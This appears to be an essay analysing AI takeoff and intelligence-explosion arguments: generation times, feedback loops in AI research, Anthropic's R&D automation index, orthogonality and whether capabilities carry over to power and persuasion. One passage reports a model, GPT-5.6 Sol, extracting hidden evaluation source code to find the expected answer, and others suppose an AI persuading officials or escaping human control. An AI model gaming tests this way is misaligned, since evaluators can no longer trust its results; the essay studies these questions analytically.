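Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*. The standard equations leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous. Suppose a capability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per month. In the continuous version, A reaches infinity after one month. If each system instead takes a month to build the next, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Growth is still extremely fast, but A is finite at every date.

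Ord proves that, however large the improvement in each round, A can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. If they do, even tiny improvements are enough, as long as they add up without limit.

He doubts that generation times can get close to zero. An AI might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI systems took over the research, continue at a fast but constant percentage rate once generations could get no shorter, and then level off.

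Ord points out that if AI simply made everything happen ten times faster, there would be a decade of progress every year. That would be an intelligence explosion by GovAI's definition, but not by that of Cunningham and colleagues, who reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Most people who worry about an explosion would presumably worry about this speedup too.

Whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on whether we plot A or its logarithm. Ord also points out that switching between scales like these can't remove a true singularity, because if A goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. But some other changes of scale can. For example, if a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes on some tasks until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity just because it has mastered those tasks, while its success rate only rises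 to 100%.

A few years of data wouldn't show which kind of growth was under way, because growth could slow down after an early acceleration or speed up after a slow start. So Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which they can measure in days.

### A score that cancels out

Cunningham and colleagues include AI capability in their model as the link between software efficiency and research. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and the extra research improves the software further. In their model, progress accelerates if each trip around this loop produces a larger improvement than the one that started it, even if an AI company hires nobody and buys no chips.

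They take r to be 1, so software efficiency doubles when research effort does. From past models, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. The loop therefore keeps accelerating if 4.5 extra points more than double research effort. They put this threshold at about 15% more research effort per point.

They have almost no direct evidence on how much a point adds, so they make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI helped programmers. Since then, Anthropic's staff have reported in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because working faster doesn't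 by itself let staff run more experiments.

I find this less reassuring than it sounds, because 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each added about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The choice of scale for capability makes no difference to this test. If Epoch had made its points half as large, doubling software efficiency would add 9 points instead of 4.5, but each point would add half as much research, so the two changes would cancel. This is an advance on Bostrom's equation, in which intelligence itself explodes.

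*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds its test around a similar quantity, a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. A number above 1 means that improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. An AI could pass this threshold well before it matched people's abilities, or still be below it after matching them. Even with the number below 1, progress could be rapid for years just because companies kept spending more.

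The term "recursive self-improvement" has caused almost as much trouble as "intelligence". The METR note lists people who use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others who reserve it for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues decided not to use it as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is. That question also helps with the disagreement described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, where some observers see the start of Good's intelligence explosion in today's AI tools and others compare them to spreadsheets and modern programming languages. People use programming languages to write better ones, but that feedback has evidently been too weak to cause an explosion.

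### Milestones and the 26% index

Some forecasters use milestones instead of a growing quantity. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Clark's milestone is AI research with no human involvement, and according to Lermen (2026), he gave it a 60% chance by the end of 2028.

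Milestones like these don't require a scale of intelligence, and outsiders could in principle check whether a company has reached one. But they don't imply any particular speed of progress afterwards. A company could replace all its programmers and find that its progress was still limited by experiments. Cost matters too. Cunningham and colleagues count AI research as automatable only if AI can match human researchers' improvements at the same cost, which excludes an AI that does an engineer's job for ten times the salary.

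One of the AI Futures Project's later milestones is superintelligence, which it defines as AI that is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition has the same problem as Chalmers' comparison with the mouse, because it assumes that we can measure the gaps.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how far automation has gone at the company. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It worked at AL3 or above on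 more than 90% of that work and at AL5 on none of it.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic does the measuring itself, using about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude investigated how people and AI did the tasks in each category, and a separate copy of Claude then assigned a level to Claude's contribution. An outside auditor would want people to check a good sample of these ratings, since Claude is rating its own work.

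Even if every rating is right, the index shows who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, and everything else takes as long as before, research goes 1.35 times as fast. OpenAI has published a chart, reproduced by Willison (2026), in which its median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 by late August. This measures input, and it would rise just as much if the money were wasted.

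### How many researchers is a better researcher?

Companies would like to convert such figures into a number of extra researchers. GovAI says that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts workforces of hundreds of thousands of AIs within a year or two, which will "grow smarter and more capable each month".

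Copies are easy to count, but an agent is not the same as a researcher. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, so by GovAI's figure they may already outnumber all the human researchers in the field. Yet METR estimated that AI had sped up well-defined work at Anthropic by a factor of only 1.3 to 3.

One reason is that agents tend to do the easy part. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the low apples. When METR set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, they found cheap improvements at first but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The human contestants, according to The Decoder, had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If an agent finds a 1% speed-up for $250, and the same job costs about $2,500 when people do it, the agent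 looks like ten researchers for the price of one. If it can't find the next speed-up at any price, it is worth no researchers for that job. "Equivalent to a million researchers" therefore has a definite meaning only for a specified kind of research.

To give such numbers a meaning for AI systems in general, a modeller needs an exchange rate between quality and quantity. Cunningham and colleagues use a formula in which each extra point on Epoch's index counts as a certain percentage more AI researchers. Available estimates of that percentage range from 16% to 35%. GPT-5 scores 24 points higher than GPT-4, so one GPT-5 would be worth between 38 and 1,400 GPT-4s. The range is wide, but the bigger problem is that for some tasks no number of GPT-4s would be enough. A modeller who uses a single exchange rate assumes that one number summarises how good a researcher is at everything research involves,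 which is very close to assuming a g for AI.

*Research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, raises the same difficulty. It matters to the argument about chips because a researcher with better taste learns more from a limited number of experiments. Anthropic has compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models released in 2025.

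This is a sensible test, but it only ranks choices. Beating a person 64% of the time could mean slightly faster progress or, if a few of the choices led to breakthroughs, much faster progress. The AI Futures Project's model extrapolates AI systems' taste from the spread among human researchers, so it extends a scale based on differences between people past the best of them. Bostrom warned against this with his example of an IQ of 6,455.

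These problems don't arise in one part of the growth model. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of the same AI, and the modeller doesn't have to say how intelligent the copies are. But if the software also makes each copy better, the modeller has to assume how much more research a better copy does. This assumption is Chalmers' proportionality thesis, with software efficiency in place of intelligence and research effort in place of the ability to design successors.

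The new version is more useful than the old one because a calculation can show that it fails. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a point on Epoch's index adds more to research effort when a larger share of the research budget is spent on running AI researchers. At the higher exchange rate, that share would have to be just over half for the loop to pass their 15% threshold, but at the lower rate even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. The AI companies haven't published this share.

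A company could also test the thesis directly with a randomised trial, which Cunningham and colleagues would like to see. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic could have given each model to half of its research teams and compared how much they achieved. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain an acceleration if the teams with the newer model got at least 15% more research done.

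## Would gains in AI research carry over to other abilities?

Suppose the teams with the newer model get 20% more research done in the trial. That would be good evidence that AI research can speed itself up. But it wouldn't show whether the models were also getting better at medicine, diplomacy or fraud, the kinds of abilities that make people worry about a takeoff. In Chalmers' terms, the trial tests G, and we would need separate evidence for H.

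H can follow G even if the two don't come from a single underlying thing, so denying that there is such a thing doesn't refute the argument. A small invented example shows this.

### Two abilities that improve each other

Suppose that building a better AI takes coding and research judgement, which is another name for research taste. Each generation keeps its maker's level of both and adds a bit more:

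new coding = coding + 0.2 × judgement

new judgement = judgement + 0.2 × coding

Suppose coding and judgement both start at 100, and each gains 20% of the other's score every generation. Both reach 120 after one generation and 144 after two, and they keep growing by 20% a generation. Neither would grow alone, because neither adds anything to itself. If better coding stopped improving judgement, judgement would stay where it was and coding would gain the same number of points each generation, so progress would be steady rather than explosive.

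The two abilities don't have to start at the same level. Suppose a system scores 150 for coding and 50 for judgement. It builds one that scores 160 and 80, which builds one that scores 176 and 112. After ten generations, the two scores are within 2% of each other.

We can also add drug design and plumbing, two abilities that play no part in the loop. Drug design improves each generation by 5% of the maker's coding level, perhaps because better programs can simulate more molecules, while plumbing doesn't improve.

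| Generation | Coding | Judgement | Drug design | Plumbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 105 | 100 |
| 5 | 249 | 249 | 137 | 100 |
| 10 | 619 | 619 | 230 | 100 |
| 20 | 3,834 | 3,834 | 1,033 | 100 |

The drug design score grows slowly at first but settles at a quarter of the coding score. At that point, 5% of the coding score is 20% of the drug design score, so the two grow at the same percentage rate. Drug design therefore tracks coding loosely but not strictly, and plumbing doesn't track it at all.

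This example has only a few links between separate skills and no general intelligence. Yet a psychologist who compared the generations would find that coding, judgement and drug design correlate at exactly 1, and might well infer a common cause. The correlation also doesn't show that coding grew sixfold in ten generations while drug design only slightly more than doubled.

So the argument doesn't need a single factor, but without one it needs more links, and each link can be weak. In this kind of loop, the long-run growth rate is the square root of the product of the two rates. If better coding added only 1% to judgement instead of 20%, the whole loop would eventually grow by about 4.5% a generation, even if better judgement still added 20% to coding.

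### When the weaker ability sets the pace

The example also lets a system make up for poor judgement with excellent coding, which may be too generous. Suppose instead that how much useful research a system does depends on whichever ability is lower, and that coding grows by 50% a generation and judgement by 5%.

| Generation | Coding | Judgement | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
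| 1 | 75 | 105 | 75 |
| 2 | 113 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 169 | 116 | 116 |
| 4 | 253 | 122 | 122 |

Output grows by about half in each of the first two generations. Then judgement becomes the limit, and output grows by 5% a generation no matter how good the coding gets. Anyone who extended the trend from the first two generations would have wrongly predicted an explosion.

A lagging ability can hold up a takeoff for years and then make it more sudden, because unused coding ability builds up in the meantime. If coding had reached 1,000 while judgement was still at 150, a new training method that raised judgement to the same level would increase output more than sixfold at once.

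Real research probably falls between the two examples. A fast programmer with poor judgement can try every idea when each test is quick and needs little computing power, but not when each test occupies a data centre for a month.

Software development offers some evidence on how much a gain in one task raises final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Releases also require someone to decide what to build, check that it works and fix it when users complain, which would explain why they didn't nearly triple along with coding activity. The result closely resembles the second table.

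This is weaker evidence about ability than it seems, though. Coding activity can go up because programmers save their work more often or write longer programs than they need. Downloads depend on how much new software people want and have time to use, and better programming tools don't give users more time. But an AI company can use its own research tools without waiting for customers to download them. Most importantly, we can't learn from a study of tools that mainly speed up coding what would happen once AI systems did the deciding and checking too.

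### Three meanings in one book

Some critics think that the word "intelligence" hides the missing links. According to one of them, Bostrom uses it in three different ways in *Superintelligence*:

- the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do
- a single quantity that a system can have more or less of
- skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end

Bostrom relies on the broad meaning when he argues that a superintelligent machine would be good at designing AI, since designing AI is one of the things people do. His equation, in which intelligence grows in proportion to itself, requires intelligence to be a single quantity. He needs the broad meaning again to conclude that the machine would also be good at hacking and persuasion. But when he argues that a very intelligent machine might have no goal except making paperclips, he seems to mean only skill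 at planning. A machine that could do everything people do could also ponder the meaning of life, and might then decide against making paperclips.

The critic concludes that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes all these steps plausible. If it means a broad collection of abilities, Bostrom has no single variable to put in his equation. A single score would give him one, but a machine could score high on an IQ test and still be useless at building AI.

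The loop of coding and judgement answers the first half of this dilemma, because each ability in a collection can have its own equation. The rest of the charge is harder to answer, but it doesn't defeat the argument either. An argument can use three concepts instead of one if it adds premises to connect them, such as "systems that get better at designing AI also get better at planning" and "systems that plan much better than people can learn to persuade them". These are tracking claims, and neither is true by definition. The critic is right that using one word for all three concepts makes these premises easy to leave out, but refuting the argument would require showing that they are false.

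### Could a Go program think about robbing a bank?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a similar objection to the argument that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the argument as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true of a different kind of intelligence. The first is true of *general* intelligence, like ours but greater, which an AI would need to escape human control. The second is true of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

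Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Believers in the argument suppose that it could work out that bribing its opponent would help it win, and that it could rob a bank to get the money, but that it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because a program that can look beyond the board far enough to think of banks should also be able to question its goal. If it can't look beyond the board, they argue, it is like existing Go programs, which can beat any human player but aren't dangerous.

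The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The program could consider the thought that killing everyone is bad, and then reject it. Greater intelligence makes you less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the thought that killing everyone is bad is false for this program. And if the program considered adopting a better goal, it would judge the new goal by how many games it would win, and would usually keep the old one.

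Häggström admits that this reply fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and obey. He doubts that such truths exist, but he doesn't claim to have proved that they don't.

Häggström seems right that a machine could reflect on its goal without changing it. But the other half of the dilemma matters more for a takeoff, because little of the takeoff argument is about the machines' goals. How does a system that is brilliant at a narrow task come to cope with the wider world? Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. Häggström would count both as finding means to an end. That's fair enough, but the soldier may still lack the general's skill.

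AI models sometimes look beyond the task their testers intended. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, extracted METR's hidden source code to find the expected answer. It didn't need to question its goal to do that, which supports Häggström's position. But a coding model that finds a shortcut in a coding test is still working within coding, so the example doesn't show that it could also plan a bank robbery.

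Häggström also says, in a footnote, that an agent becomes more intelligent if it improves on at least one dimension and gets worse on none. Leike and Hutter considered an equally strict standard for environments. By Häggström's definition, if an AI builds a successor that is three times as good at coding and 1% worse at poetry, the successor isn't more intelligent. A takeoff could therefore transform the world without counting as an increase in intelligence, if the machines lost one minor skill in the process.

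### Does the whole economy have to explode?

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that the loop is much wider than a few abilities inside an AI company. He says people have always used their latest tools to build the next ones, and a new machine is the product of an enormous collection of older tools, with human ingenuity as just one part. If a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, he argues, progress would soon depend on producing more hardware and energy. That would require improving the whole economy, which nearly everyone is already working on. He therefore thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

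He borrows an example from Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips, the chips make the computers faster, and faster computers take over more of the design work. Like the corporations in Hanson's argument, Intel already improves itself. But Naam says that Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got bigger, as it did at other large technology firms.

Company growth is an odd measure of this loop because it depends on demand for chips. The transistor counts that Thorstad cites rose by about 41% a year for fifty years, which is impressive for a feedback loop. Intel's loop also included hundreds of human designers who didn't get faster as the computers did, so it may have been held back by its slowest part. Anyone who expects AI to replace those designers can agree with Naam about Intel and still expect the next loop to run faster. Vinding replies that something else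 would then be the slowest part.

Vinding also compares intelligence to a country's GDP, which is a single, informative number but results from countless different things. Nobody fears that GDP will explode once it reaches a certain level. The comparison works well against the idea that a high enough score must set off an explosion, but less well against the loop of coding and judgement. Vinding describes a loop of the same form, in which better materials lead to more energy, then to more knowledge, and then to better materials again. He also accepts that the world economy's growth rate has jumped in the past.

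Defenders of takeoff arguments can also limit the feedback loop to AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to sceptics, points out that AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so they don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt it. If these companies can get large gains from software on the chips they already have, AI research could speed up for a while without much change in the rest of the economy. Vinding's point would then apply mainly to abilities outside the loop. For example, even if an AI system could design new drugs quickly, people would still have to make them and test them on patients.

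### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that intelligence isn't well defined, especially between species, and isn't what matters for AI's effects. They would rather talk about *power*, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They propose to unpack intelligence into "distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025).

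There is good reason to distinguish intelligence from power. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) adds that by this definition nobody has ever been more intelligent than Stalin. Stalin could order other people to build a canal, which depended much more on his position than on any knowledge of engineering.

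Power is a reasonable choice for H, because it is close to what people fear. It would be a poor choice for G, because a theory of what builds better AI has to be about abilities, and power can change when abilities don't. A model on a computer with no network connection may be able to design a better model than any human team could, but it can modify very little. If somebody plugs in a cable, its power rises sharply although its abilities haven't changed.

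So the useful question is whether more capable AI would also become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think it mostly wouldn't, at least not quickly. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems. A system can't remove these limits by improving its own design. This is why they barely discuss self-improvement, which the AI Futures Project regards as the main point of disagreement.

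The AI Futures Project replies that a sufficiently capable AI could also loosen the outside limits, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. That would require it to be very good at persuading people. If its persuasive ability improves with its skill at AI research, greater capability can still bring greater power. Otherwise, the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe seem much harder to overcome.

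### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their self-interest. They think chess is different because a computer can gain a decisive advantage there from calculation alone.

They argue that forecasting has a limit because some events are partly a matter of chance. If the best possible poll analysis gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster who always picks such favourites will be wrong about three times in ten. If good human teams are already close to this limit, a machine with a thousand times their programming ability can be only slightly better at forecasting. Forecasting would then be an H that levels off however much G grows.

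The AI Futures Project accepts that there are limits but sees no reason to put them at the human level. In 1980, anyone looking for the limit of forecasting ability would have picked professional pundits. Then researchers found "superforecasters", amateurs who did better than the previous best, and later teams of superforecasters did better still. It would be a strange coincidence if today's best forecasters had reached the limit.

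AI as Normal Technology answers that this history supports its case, because people's abilities come more from their tools and training than from biology, so better AI will often improve the human forecasters too. That is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to test. The more AI the forecasters are allowed to use, the less the comparison measures human ability, and if they can use the system they are competing against, they can hardly do worse than it.

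In a newer study of persuasion, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results make it hard to maintain that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion in general.

This doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who limited their prediction to persuading people against their own interests. A donation costs the donor money, but many people are glad to have given. Persuading a security guard to hand over a password is different, because the guard has been told to expect tricks and could lose their job.

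The result is also better evidence of how persuasive AI is now than of whether persuasion improves along with AI research. The models learned from an enormous amount of text in which people argue, sell and plead, and their skill may come entirely from that text rather than from progress in automated AI research. A better test would compare successive models to see whether those that improved most at AI research also improved most at persuasion. Even then, a developer who trained the models on both would produce the same pattern without gains in one carrying over to the other.

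### A jumbo jet or a snake

The AI Futures Project doesn't think the word "intelligence" needs replacing. It cites Garfinkel and colleagues' 2017 paper *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which jokingly uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. "Large" isn't well defined either, since a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by length but not by width. We can still call a jumbo jet larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

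The joke is a good answer to anyone who says that comparisons of intelligence are always meaningless. It works because the jet is ahead on every dimension people ordinarily have in mind, so we don't have to decide how much each one counts. Similarly, Mozart is ahead of the shrew on nearly everything except climbing and catching insects. The tracking premise is supposed to establish that future AI will be ahead of us in this way. If only some of its abilities keep growing, it will be more like the snake, which is ahead on some dimensions but not others.

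The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect something like the snake. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* they argue that there are countless possible goals and environments, and only arbitrary ways to weigh them against one another. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula might give a very different result. They call human minds "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", because AI mixes superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

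One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is image recognition. Researchers can make a program completely mislabel a photo by altering it in ways that people don't notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which don't show that the people they fool are stupid. They conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence.

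This is sensible advice, but the paper is a conceptual argument, and its examples of what AI can't do are mostly old. It also concerns the level of a system's abilities, while tracking is about how they change. Suppose a system scores 1,000 on coding and 10 on understanding everyday scenes, and its successor scores 2,000 and 20. Both systems are extremely uneven, but the two abilities have grown at the same rate. If instead a system scores 100 on everything and its successor scores 200 on coding and 100 on the rest, the first system is even, but nothing has carried over. We can't tell from a single model's strange profile which of these is happening.

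Uneven abilities could even make a takeoff happen sooner. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that we may be caught off guard if we expect AI to become like us before it surpasses us. Schneider calls systems with such mixed abilities "savant systems". A machine that can't follow a story or load a dishwasher could still be good enough at coding and research judgement to start the loop.
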